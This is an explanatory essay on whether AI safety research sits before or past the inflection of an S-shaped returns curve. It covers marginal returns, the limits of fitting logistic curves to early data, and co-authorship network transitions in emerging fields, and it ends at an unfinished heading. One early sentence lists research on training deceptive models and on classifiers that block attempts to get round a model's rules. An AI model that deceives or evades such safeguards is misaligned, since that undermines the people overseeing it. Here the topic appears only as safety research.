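# Indicators of where AI safety research stands on an S-shaped returns curve

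## The S-shaped returns curve and the question about AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to keep powerful artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that compares ways of doing good by their results), uses a cleaning robot to illustrate the difficulty. An engineer has to write a numerical reward that teaches the robot to clean, and the reward has to work even when a baby crawls into the room or a priceless vase stands in the way. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that studies how to build systems that pursue what people actually want. The field also includes more practical work. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed 39 projects. They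 include training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, building classifiers that block attempts to get round a model's rules, and training AI systems to do alignment research.

People who fund AI safety research, or are considering working in it, want to know how much one more researcher or dollar would add. That depends on how the value of research grows with effort, and in a young field that growth may not be steady.

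### The phases of the curve

A returns curve plots the total value of a field's research against the total effort put into it. Its slope at any point is the marginal return, the extra value that one more unit of effort produces. An S-shaped curve starts almost flat, steepens, and then flattens again. The curve would be a straight line if every researcher added as much as the last.

The numbers below are invented. A unit of effort might be fifty people working for a year, and the scale of value is arbitrary.

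| Units of effort | Total value | Marginal return of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 21 | 12 |
| 5 | 37 | 16 |
| 6 | 49 | 12 |
| 7 | 55 | 6 |
| 8 | 58 | 3 |

The first two units fall in the pre-threshold phase, where added effort yields little. From the third unit to the fifth, the field is in its accelerating phase, where each unit yields clearly more than the one before. The curve stops steepening and starts to flatten at the inflection point, around the fifth unit. In the saturating phase that follows, total value still rises, but each unit adds less than the one before. Donny Feng calls roughly the same stages lag, growth and maturity in an essay on choosing between causes. The inflection point has an exact mathematical meaning, but placing the threshold takes judgement, because the marginal return is already rising before it and no exact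 point separates "little" from "clearly more".

The third and seventh units both add 6, so knowing a field's current marginal return exactly is not enough to identify its phase. We would also need to know whether that return was rising or falling.

Economists often use a different measure, the returns elasticity, or the percentage rise in output from one percent more effort. Going from five units to six raises effort by 20 percent and total value by 32 percent, an elasticity of about 1.6. The field is already past its inflection point, because the sixth unit added less value than the fifth, even though total value grew by a larger percentage than effort. An elasticity below one is better evidence of the saturating phase, because on an S-curve that starts from zero it can only occur there. This happens with the seventh unit, where 17 percent more effort brings 12 percent more value.

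80,000 Hours uses a related measure called solvability, the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. The organisation suggests 10 percent or more for a problem where progress is easy and perhaps 1 percent where it is slow. On an S-curve, solvability changes as the field grows. If a complete solution were worth 60 in the table, doubling from one unit to two would solve about 3 percent of the problem, while doubling from two to four would solve 30 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a problem is hard, or only that few people have started working on it.

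### What the phase means for one more researcher

In the pre-threshold phase, a single newcomer adds little, but a large group can add much more per head. The three units that take the field from two to five add 34 in total, more than 11 each, although the unit just before them added only 2. A funder who can pay for all three units therefore has a reason to enter that a small donor lacks, unless the small donor expects others to follow. Splitting a budget between several pre-threshold fields is a poor plan, because the money may run out in each before returns pick up. In the saturating phase the advice reverses, because another researcher still helps but may well help more elsewhere.

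The phase also affects how people should estimate the value of a career. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* assumed a 10 percent chance that alignment researchers would avert disaster in the scenarios where their work could matter, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that one more person adds less than the average person does, because 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. The objection is right if returns are diminishing, but in the accelerating phase the division underestimates what one more person adds. After three units in the table, the average return per unit is 3, but the third unit added 6.

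Money and researchers can also be at different points on the curve. Feng suggests that AI safety may be short of qualified people rather than money, and people take years to train. If so, an extra qualified person would help a lot, but extra money would do little when it cannot buy such a person's time.

### Why returns may rise before they fall

Effective altruists usually assume that returns fall from the start. They commonly judge causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness, and they count neglect in a cause's favour because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities. Saulius Šimčikas came to doubt this while looking at very obscure causes in animal welfare, including baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on them, which he at first thought was an advantage. But a newcomer would have no earlier knowledge to build on. A new organisation would employ only beginners,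 with no mentors, and would have to win support for a problem that donors had never heard of. Someone expanding suicide hotlines would face none of these difficulties, because existing organisations already know how to run one.

Šimčikas considered this a minor argument. What people learn by trying a new cause could outweigh the set-up costs, and he warned against writing off a cause just because nobody can yet see how to help. Readers of his post pointed out that neighbouring fields have already covered some of these costs, since animal advocates already know how to run campaigns. The same could be true of AI safety, which can take tools and trained people from machine learning. That would shorten the flat part of its curve but not remove it.

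Set-up costs are one source of rising returns. Feng adds learning from experience and network effects, in which each new participant makes earlier contributions more useful. A research field plausibly has all three. Someone has to write the software that later experiments run on, and a shared vocabulary becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Feng contrasts these with work that is modular, additive and independent, such as handing out bed nets against malaria, where one net does not make the next more effective. He also claims that most real-life returns are S-shaped, but he supports this with examples (solar power, alternatives to meat) rather than a survey of causes.

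Returns fall later on because sensible people choose the most promising opportunities first. In research, they solve the easiest problems early, and the remaining ones take more work for each result.

The philosopher Will MacAskill applied the same idea to AI in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2020. He said that "it's actually an S curve" and that diminishing returns were not quite the right model. If nobody had ever discussed AI and people suddenly decided it was important, they would not know what to do, and their early effort would go into finding out where anyone could contribute. He thought war between great powers was in this state, because people agreed that it mattered but had few ideas about what to do. For AI, he said, the community had already done the work of building the infrastructure, and AI itself was booming, so there was reason to continue working on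 it.

In the same interview, MacAskill put the existential risk of the century (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) at 1 percent, down from 20 percent when he had deferred to a colleague, and said that AI now stood out less for him. His point about set-up costs does not depend on how high the risk is, but it was a judgement he made in conversation, without measurements to support it. He also doubted that small causes such as AI risk could absorb large numbers of people as climate change can, and a field with that limit would saturate early.

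### Where people place AI safety

The clearest disagreement about where AI safety sits on the curve comes from a forum exchange. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland compared the cost of saving present lives through work on existential risk with the cost of doing so through other charities. A commenter guessed that the first billion dollars of work on existential risk would be very cost-effective, and that money spent after tens or hundreds of billions would do 10 to 100 times less good. Lifland replied that this was not obvious for AI. The field seemed "pre-paradigmatic" to him, meaning that it lacked the shared problems and methods of a mature science, so there might be no easy gains. He was also unsure whether past work, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. In effect, he was saying that the field had not yet reached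 the threshold, or at least that nobody could assume it had.

The main rival view, that returns are logarithmic, also appears in the discussion under Lifland's post. One participant's best guess was logarithmic returns "the whole way down", with perhaps some increasing returns within the first 100 people or $100 million. Another found logarithmic returns reasonable and said that published cost-effectiveness models had assumed them for roughly the first $3 billion of spending on the safety of artificial general intelligence. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same value, and the marginal return is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. A dollar spent after the first $10 billion does a tenth as much as one spent after the first $1 billion, and a dollar spent after the first $100 billion does a hundredth as much, which agrees with the commenter's range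 of 10 to 100.

There is a good argument for the logarithmic view even if every problem has a threshold. Suppose nobody knows how much work a problem needs, and the answer is equally likely to lie below 10 researcher-years, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. The first 10 researcher-years then have a one-in-three chance of solving the problem, as do the next 90 and the 900 after that. Expected value rises by equal steps for each tenfold increase in effort, which is a logarithmic curve, although the solution arrives all at once. With many such problems, some turn out to be easy and give early returns.

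This works only if the problems are separate. If progress on all of them requires the same missing tools or the same few mentors, early effort produces little on any of them and the curve again starts flat. So the dispute depends a good deal on whether the early obstacles in AI safety affected particular problems or the whole field. Even a participant who accepts a small stretch of increasing returns would say it ended long ago, when the field had about 100 people.

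Karnofsky's 2025 interview supports a third position, that the field has passed its threshold and each addition now counts for much more than it did. He said the work used to be frustrating and gave little feedback, but there are now many "shovel-ready" projects with clear goals, and people who try to solve a problem can usually find out whether they have. This fits the S-curve well, because a field needs feedback to learn. He still called the science of making AI safe immature. Karnofsky works at the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in a company that does this kind of work.

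His account is decent evidence that the marginal return was higher in 2025 than some years earlier. It is weaker evidence that the return is still rising, since a field just past its inflection point would also have plenty of good projects. It also doesn't show that safety researchers' effort caused the change. More capable models gave them better things to experiment on, which could have raised the return at every level of effort.

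Almost nobody in these discussions claims outright that AI safety is saturated. One participant under Lifland's post asked whether the easy opportunities were already gone, given how much trouble charities concerned with the long-term future reported in finding new things to fund. Another explanation, based on Feng's point about talent, is that funders may run short of projects because too few people can lead them, which is a problem of a field that has not yet reached its threshold.

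### Why every indicator is a proxy

All these positions concern the value of AI safety research, which nobody can observe directly. That value lies mostly in how much the research lowers the chance of a disaster, and nobody can rerun history without the research to measure the difference. Researchers can observe indicators, such as the number of papers, the number of people able to supervise others, or the overlap between different experts' lists of open problems. Inferring the phase from an indicator requires an assumption about how the indicator relates to value. If twice as many people write twice as many papers, a chart of papers over time rises steeply even though the return per person has not changed. Even with a perfect record of the early part of a curve, its later course is hard to predict.

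Research output may be a very poor indicator of value. *Against neglectedness* describes causes in which progress does little good until someone combines all of it at the end. If alignment is such a cause, papers and partial results could accumulate for years while the value of the research stayed near zero. *When is AI safety research harmful* raises the possibility that the value is negative. Research that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them more capable and more likely to be released to the public, and if safety is very hard, some of the systems that looked safe will not be.

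Effort is also uncertain, because it is unclear whose work to count. Many machine learning academics do research that helps with safety as a by-product. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* agreed that such work had contributed a good deal, but expected its returns to diminish much faster than those of research aimed at safety. If these academics are included, the field is large and its returns are modest for its size, whereas counting only specialists gives a small field that may owe much of its progress to outsiders.

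## What an unfinished growth curve can show

The easiest record to find for a young field is a yearly count, such as the number of AI safety papers published. A chart of that count plots output against time, whereas a returns curve plots value against effort. The two can have quite different shapes because effort changes from year to year.

### Output over time and returns to effort

Suppose a field's total output is the square root of the total effort put into it. Returns then diminish from the start: the first 100 units of effort yield 10 units of output, but the next 10 units of output take another 300 units of effort. If total effort grows by 21 percent a year, total output still grows by 10 percent a year, because the square root of 1.21 is 1.10.

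| Year | Total effort | Total output | Output from one more unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 259 | 16.1 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 673 | 25.9 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 4,526 | 67.3 | 0.007 |

One more unit of effort adds about a seventh as much output in year 20 as at the start. Yet the output column is an exponential curve, so someone who saw only that column might think the field was in its accelerating phase.

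The growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of effort multiplied by the returns elasticity, and a chart of output over time shows only the product. Output that grows by 10 percent a year could come from an elasticity of 0.5 and effort growing by 21 percent, or from an elasticity of 2 and effort growing by about 5 percent. Returns would be rising strongly in the second case, but the chart would look the same. If funding stops growing, output may also level off even though the next researcher would add more than the last one did.

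People who forecast the cost of technologies have the same problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compares two rules. Under what the paper calls Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, the two rules are "observationally equivalent", because the yearly trend in costs equals the yearly growth of production multiplied by a fixed exponent. For solar panels, the paper estimates an exponent of −0.38 and production growth of 0.318 a year on a logarithmic scale. Multiplied together, these give −0.121, the measured cost trend. Across 51 products, from beer to hard disks, Wright's law produced only slightly better forecasts than Moore's.

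Uneven growth in production would make it possible to tell the two rules apart. Lafond and colleagues' formula for forecast errors shows that the more production growth fluctuates, the more precisely one can estimate the exponent. In a research field, the informative years would be those when funding jumped or collapsed. Even then, progress may cause growth rather than result from it, since falling prices raise sales and promising results attract researchers.

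### A formula for S-shaped returns

The square root has no pre-threshold phase. A simple formula that does have one is

V = L·E² / (K² + E²)

Here V is total value, E is total effort, L is the ceiling that value approaches, and K is the effort at which value reaches half of L. When E is much smaller than K, the denominator is nearly constant, so doubling effort roughly quadruples value. Once E is much larger than K, the fraction is close to one and further effort adds almost no value.

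The marginal return is the slope of this curve, 2LK²E / (K² + E²)². It rises until the inflection point at E = K/√3, or about 0.58K, where value is a quarter of L, and then falls. Multiplying the slope by E/V gives the elasticity, 2K² / (K² + E²), which falls steadily as effort grows.

| Effort, as a multiple of K | Value, as a share of L | Marginal return, in units of L/K | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
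| 0.1 | 1% | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| 0.58 | 25% | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Marginal returns start to fall well before returns become less than proportional to effort. They fall once effort passes 0.58K, where the elasticity is still 1.5, while returns are below proportional, with an elasticity under one, only after K. Between the two points, each new unit of effort adds less than the one before it but more than the average of all earlier units, so the average keeps rising. Effort has to grow by 73 percent to get from the first point to the second, which takes almost three years at 21 percent a year, and total value doubles over that time.

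The elasticity at the inflection point depends on the formula. It is 1.5 with squares, but if the formula has cubes instead, it is 2 and the inflection comes at a third of the ceiling. A field with a measured elasticity of 1.6 would therefore be short of its inflection point if the formula uses squares, but past it if the formula uses cubes.

Under the formula, if effort grows at a constant percentage rate, value over time follows a logistic curve, the best-known S-shaped growth curve. If effort grew by 21 percent a year, value would at first grow by about 46 percent a year. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where value is half the ceiling and effort equals K. At this growth rate, the curve would keep getting steeper for almost three years after the marginal return on effort had started to fall.

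### What early data reveal about a logistic curve

Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, list the logistic curve among the standard models of how ideas and knowledge spread. Its equation is

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the current level, y′ is the speed at which it rises, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The bracket is the damping term. It is close to one while y is far below the ceiling, so growth is almost exactly exponential at first, and it shrinks to zero as y approaches L.

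Suppose y has reached 1. The current growth rate is 0.99k if the ceiling is 100 and 0.999k if it is 1,000. To tell these apart, an observer would have to measure growth to within one percent and know k from another source, because a slightly different k could produce the same gap.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that early data give a good estimate of the growth rate k but little information about the ceiling or the inflection point, because both depend on damping that has hardly begun. It cites an analysis by Daly and colleagues in which, once growth had passed the inflection point, new data helped to estimate the ceiling but no longer helped much with k.

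This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the available data could, even in principle, distinguish one curve from another. A logistic curve has three unknowns (k, L and the starting level), so three exact measurements are enough to identify it, but real measurements contain errors. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) separates structural identifiability, which assumes unlimited, error-free data, from practical identifiability. A model can have the first without the second. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), the ceiling of a simulated logistic curve was identifiable from early and middle data, but the range of plausible values was extremely wide.

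The difficulty is greater if nobody knows that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues replace the damping term 1 − y/L with the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. Below half the ceiling L, the new term stays at exactly 1, so growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, it falls linearly to zero at L.

Two such curves with the same starting level and growth rate, but ceilings of 100 and 1,000, are identical until y reaches 50. The first then slows and levels off at 100, while the second continues exponentially to 500 before slowing. An analyst could not distinguish them from measurements below 50, even with unlimited perfect data. The analyst could still fit a logistic curve to those measurements and obtain a ceiling, but the ceiling would come from the assumed shape of the curve. The paper calls the result "spurious certainty".

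Real growth seldom slows abruptly at half its ceiling, and Sandberg and colleagues describe functions that do so as crude approximations. In a more realistic example, they simulated a contagion in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 percent, using two combinations of immunity and incubation period. The case totals were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely. The spread of a new technology is similarly hard to predict from early data if its early adopters differ from later ones. The first researchers to enter a field may also be unusual, in which case their output is a poor guide to what a much larger group would produce.

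### Forecasts that place the inflection too early

Errors of this kind can be systematic. In another contagion simulation, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as the case total grew. The fitted inflection stayed near the date of each forecast until the true inflection at around day 20. Early estimates of the ceiling also tended towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve has its inflection at half its ceiling.

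A fit that puts the inflection at about the present is very weak evidence that growth is about to slow. One suggestion is to treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, but this assumes that resistance to growth sets in gradually. If resistance starts very early, the estimate can be too high.

Their main historical example is peak oil forecasting. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Other forecasters have since repeatedly predicted an imminent global peak, but world production has kept rising. They had plenty of data and good reason to believe that production had a ceiling, since oil is finite. Not all of them fitted S-curves, so their record doesn't test that method alone, but it does show that knowing a limit exists is little help in predicting when growth will reach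 it.

AI capabilities are a recent case. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the time horizon of AI systems. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that would take a professional an hour. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their paper. They presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and accepted that the data alone could not rule out either. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the next model released departed from their curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data up to May 2026 and did not dispute the exponential trend.

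The fit had the bias expected from the contagion simulation, even though it closely matched past data. This one failed forecast does not show that the trend will continue.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the vertical axis, the time a task takes a person, is an uneven measure of how hard the task is for an AI system. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with task length, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The shape of a growth curve thus depends partly on the unit of measurement. Even a logistic curve with upper limit L becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of y/(L − y) instead of y. The value of safety research has no agreed unit, so part of the disagreement about the shape of its returns curve could be about how to measure value.

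A visible slowdown is better evidence than a curve fitted to data with no slowdown, but it can also mislead. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain with data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks after the lockdown began. The curve of active cases was already bending. The model matched the data well, yet it gave only a 26 percent chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. In its other outcomes, the lockdown slowed the exponential growth but did not end it. Cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which may have made the difference. The uncertainty remained when the model was given complete, error-free simulated data from the growth phase, so bad records alone don't explain it.

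A research field could slow down in the same way. If its paper count went from doubling every two years to doubling every four, the curve would bend, but the field would not necessarily be near a ceiling.

### What does help to locate the inflection

If the ceiling is known from an independent source, an observer can measure how far the curve has risen toward it. In an epidemic, for example, the number of people infected cannot exceed the population. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling, but they would trust it only where the ceiling is not estimated from the fitted curve. The ceiling estimates in the paper that proposed the rule were far too low.

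Even a ceiling calculated from physics can be wrong. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traces the history of optical lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In the late 1970s, experts calculated that it could not print features smaller than about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They divided the shortest wavelength they considered practical, 0.24 microns, by the largest lens aperture they thought chip makers could use, about 0.17. Lens makers then produced lenses with much larger apertures, chip makers learned to work with a smaller margin for focusing errors, and new light-sensitive coatings improved the image. By 1994, experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns.

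The formula behind the 1.4-micron limit was sound, but the industry's experts treated the lenses, coatings and working habits of the time as permanent. Henderson plotted progress against both time and cumulative research effort, and both curves looked much as theory predicts for a maturing technology. Using effort, the right horizontal axis, did not prevent the experts from announcing the technology's end too early.

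AI safety research has a ceiling of a sort, since it cannot reduce the chance of a disaster below zero. This is not much help in practice, because nobody can say how much of the reduction has already happened or whether research alone could achieve all of it.

Data from beyond the inflection point help more. For the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* describes a method that could detect turning points in the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto 5 to 10 days after they occurred. Detecting a turning point after it has passed is more useful to a historian of a field than to a funder deciding where the next grant should go. The delay would also be much longer in a research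 field, where many indicators yield only one observation a year.

Passing an inflection doesn't necessarily mean that growth is ending, either. The Toronto outbreak levelled off and then began a second wave. Similarly, Ge and colleagues model a technology's overall capability as the product of several S-curves with inflection points spread out over time, and prove that this product can keep growing rapidly until the last curve passes its inflection. If a research field keeps finding new methods, the exhaustion of one method may be weak evidence about the whole field.

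The third kind of help is evidence about the mechanism behind the growth, which Sandberg and colleagues consider the main remedy. They tested a small version of the idea on a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, using five noisy measurements from before the inflection. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker support than it looks, because the estimates were also more scattered when the growth rate was known, and because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

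The Zika work has a more convincing example. Mosquitoes spread the disease, and in Brazil their numbers fall sharply from May each year. The researchers could therefore expect the turning point to come before May 2016 whatever the case counts looked like, without extending the curve.

When nobody understands the mechanism behind a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Applied to AI progress since 2019, the rule predicts about seven more years of progress, with a 22 percent chance of less than two. Sandberg and colleagues accept a related rule for guessing when an inflection will come if the starting date is known, but they advise caution. The starting date of AI safety research is debatable, and a different date would give a different estimate.

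Evidence about what drives returns is easier to find. An observer can check whether a field still lacks tools, concepts and mentors. If new researchers can find supervisors and their work depends on earlier results in the field, some causes of rising returns are present. If experienced people increasingly work on minor variations of solved problems, returns have probably begun to fall. These observations can't be used to date the inflection point, but they provide information about the causes of the curve's shape that yearly totals almost entirely lack.

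## How collaboration networks change when a field forms

When a field acquires shared concepts and tools, people from different research groups can work together more easily, and their collaborations appear in the author lists of their papers. Co-authorship is therefore one of the few signals related to the causes of rising returns that anyone can compute from public data. Researchers trying to detect new fields also use several cruder signals.

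### Criteria for an emerging field

In *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), Rotolo, Hicks and Martin compared 12 studies that define the term and drew five attributes from them: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The studies had little in common. Nine mentioned impact and seven uncertainty, but only four mentioned coherence, three growth and two novelty. A technology has coherence when the people working on it form a lasting community, partly separate from the fields they came from. According to *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022), a later version of the list for research topics replaces prominent impact with scientific impact.

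Rotolo and colleagues divide a technology's history into three periods. Before emergence, novelty and uncertainty are high, several communities work on the idea, and growth is slow or has not started. During emergence, one community forms and the numbers of papers and researchers rise rapidly. Afterwards, growth levels off or declines, and the community has regular conferences and its own journals.

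They drew each attribute as an S-curve across these periods, with two of the five curves falling instead of rising. The curves are sketches, not fits to data, so they are not evidence that returns to research are S-shaped. A technology meets the growth criterion only by comparison with others in its domain, so AI safety would have to meet the demanding standard of growing faster than machine learning. Paper counts are enough to check growth, but not whether a field is coherent.

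### Epidemic models and bursts of vocabulary

In the 1960s, William Goffman and others adapted epidemic models to describe how ideas spread. In these models, researchers who already publish on an idea "infect" others who come into contact with it. Vitanov and Ausloos's survey includes one that describes how scientists in an established field start working in one of its subfields, as machine learning researchers might move into AI safety.

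Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, added a training period. They divided people into those who might take up the idea (S), those who are learning it (E), those who publish on it (I) and those who have stopped. The equations for the two middle groups are

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

N is the total number of people, and β measures how effectively contact with an active researcher draws someone in. Training takes 1/κ years on average, but further contact with active researchers, measured by ρ, can shorten it. People then publish for 1/γ years, and each of them brings in β/γ others on average. If training is long, a surge of recruits won't show up in the author counts for years.

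The model closely fitted the number of authors in six fields, including research on prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease), where the total followed an S-curve, and cosmological inflation (a theory of the early universe), where it rose almost in a straight line. But the team adjusted nine numbers for each field, five rates and four starting group sizes, and a model that flexible can fit many curves whether or not ideas really spread by contact.

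The same paper has a measure closer to returns. In each field, the number of new papers in a year was proportional to a power of the number of new authors that year. If the exponent is above one, papers per new author rise as more people arrive, which Bettencourt and colleagues take as a sign of new opportunities. They take an exponent below one as a sign that a subject is running out, and they found both among their six fields. But established authors also write papers, so the ratio can rise because a field has accumulated experienced people. The ratio also gives trivial and important papers equal weight.

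Another approach is to look for bursts in vocabulary. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg suggested that a sudden rise in documents sharing certain key terms may signal a discovery. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, object that many such bursts come from hype on blogs and message boards. A field's earliest papers are also hard to find by vocabulary, because the new jargon has not settled and authors still use older terms.

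### How scattered groups become one network

In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), Bettencourt and Kaiser measured who works with whom in nine fields. They treated each field as a network in which each author is a point and a permanent link joins any two authors who have published together in that field.

The first step is to count authors and links as the field grows. In all nine fields, the count of links E followed a power of the number of authors N:

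E = A·N^α

A is a constant, and α is the densification exponent. The number of links per author stays constant if α is 1 and rises as the network grows if α is greater than 1. Research on cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) had an exponent of 1.21. Each doubling of its authors multiplied the links by about 2.3 and raised the average number of co-authors per person, 2E/N, by 16 percent.

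The horizontal axis here is the number of authors. On this axis, all nine fields follow the same kind of curve, and the fit is almost perfect for nanotechnology and sustainability science. The fields look quite different from one another when plotted by year, because people joined them at different speeds.

The second step is to find when the separate groups join up. For example, 12 researchers might begin as six pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on). Three new papers then join neighbouring pairs into three groups of four. A paper by researchers 4 and 5 joins two of those groups, and a paper by 8 and 9 adds the third. Finally, 12 writes a paper with 1.

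| Links | Average co-authors per person | Groups | Share in the largest group | Size of the other groups (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | six of 2 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.5 | three of 4 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | one of 8, one of 4 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 11 | 1.8 | one of 12 | 100% | 0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | one of 12 | 100% | 0 |

The three links after the first six raised the largest group's share from 17 to 33 percent. The next two, which were also ordinary papers, raised it to 100 percent. In a real field, the group that comes to contain most of the authors is called the giant component. Bettencourt and Kaiser studied its sudden appearance, a transition that physicists call percolation.

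The last column of the table can be used to find the transition. It is the sum of the squared sizes of all groups except the largest, divided by the number of authors. This value rises as medium-sized groups form and falls as they merge into the largest, so its peak marks the point where the giant component starts to dominate.

With 11 links, the researchers form a chain in which two people are on average 4.3 steps apart. The twelfth link closes the chain into a ring, which reduces the average to 3.3 without adding anyone to the group. A falling average distance is a sign that a network has become dense as well as connected.

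*Scale-Free Identity* (Lietz, 2016) recounts the classic result of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi that, if links form at random, a giant component forms once people have more than one link each on average. The nine fields needed between 1.65 and 4.01 links per person on average. One reason is that many links stay inside a research group. A paper with five authors gives each of them four co-authors without connecting them to anyone else.

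Bettencourt and Kaiser also claim that all nine fields go through the transition in the same way, though at different thresholds. Just past the threshold, the share of authors in the giant component grew roughly with the square root of the amount by which the average number of co-authors exceeded it. The best fit also implied that a newly formed field looks like a string of tight groups, with only a few people connecting each group to the next. They call the evidence for a universal pattern suggestive, which seems right for nine fields with noisy data near the transition.

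The string of groups matters more for a young field than the square root does, because it implies that a few mobile people make many of the connections. In their 2008 report, Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that these are often postdoctoral researchers, who change institution every few years. Postdoctoral posts lasted about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, and the biomedical fields densified more slowly. Bettencourt and Kaiser present this explanation as preliminary.

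### No universal critical mass

The number of authors at the transition varied enormously.

| Field | Authors in the dataset | Densification exponent | Authors at the transition | Average co-authors at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 | 3.67 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 | 2.03 |
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 | 1.65 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 | 4.01 |
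| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 | 2.85 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 | 2.16 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 | 2.00 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.72 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.05 |

Sustainability science needed about 350 times as many authors as H5N1 influenza to reach critical mass, so no single head count marks that threshold for research fields in general. The number of AI safety researchers alone therefore cannot show that their field has passed it. These author counts also aren't comparable to a count of active or full-time researchers, because they include everyone who had ever published in the field.

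The individual thresholds are also unreliable. *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, an earlier version of the study by Bettencourt and Kaiser, covers seven of the nine fields with the same author totals and exponents, but it puts the transition in string theory at 79 authors instead of 915, and in nanotechnology at 5,605 instead of 1,460. Thresholds vary widely in both versions, so that conclusion still holds, but any single number could be wrong by a factor of ten.

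The H5N1 and carbon nanotube exponents each stayed the same to two decimal places between the 2008 report and the 2015 paper, although the datasets changed greatly in size. The H5N1 dataset grew from 1,281 authors to 66,629, while the carbon nanotube dataset shrank from 25,464 to 4,190. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the exponents had been re-estimated for the 2015 paper, so it is safer not to rely on small differences between fields.

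### Cold fusion and other weak cases

The 2008 report includes one field that failed, cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists in Utah claimed that nuclear fusion could take place in a simple device at room temperature, but other laboratories could not confirm it. Bettencourt and Kaiser found 871 papers by 1,637 authors. Some successful fields had fewer authors when their giant component formed, but cold fusion never formed one. Its densification exponent was 0.99 ± 0.02, so the average number of co-authors did not rise as people joined.

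This is the best evidence that the network measures something other than size, but it is only one case. The abstract of the journal version, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, does refer to "pathological fields" in the plural and says they seemingly never undergo the transition.

A field with an exponent near one is not necessarily a dead end. Before about 1995, quantum computing had no unifying framework, and its network grew slightly without becoming denser. After new quantum algorithms appeared, it densified like the others. In 1993, this measure could not have distinguished quantum computing from cold fusion. H5N1 influenza is also hard to interpret, because its exponent was barely above one but its threshold is the lowest in the table. The 2008 report attributes the field's growth to public fear of a pandemic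 and questions whether it had yet produced concepts of its own.

### A test on 50 topics

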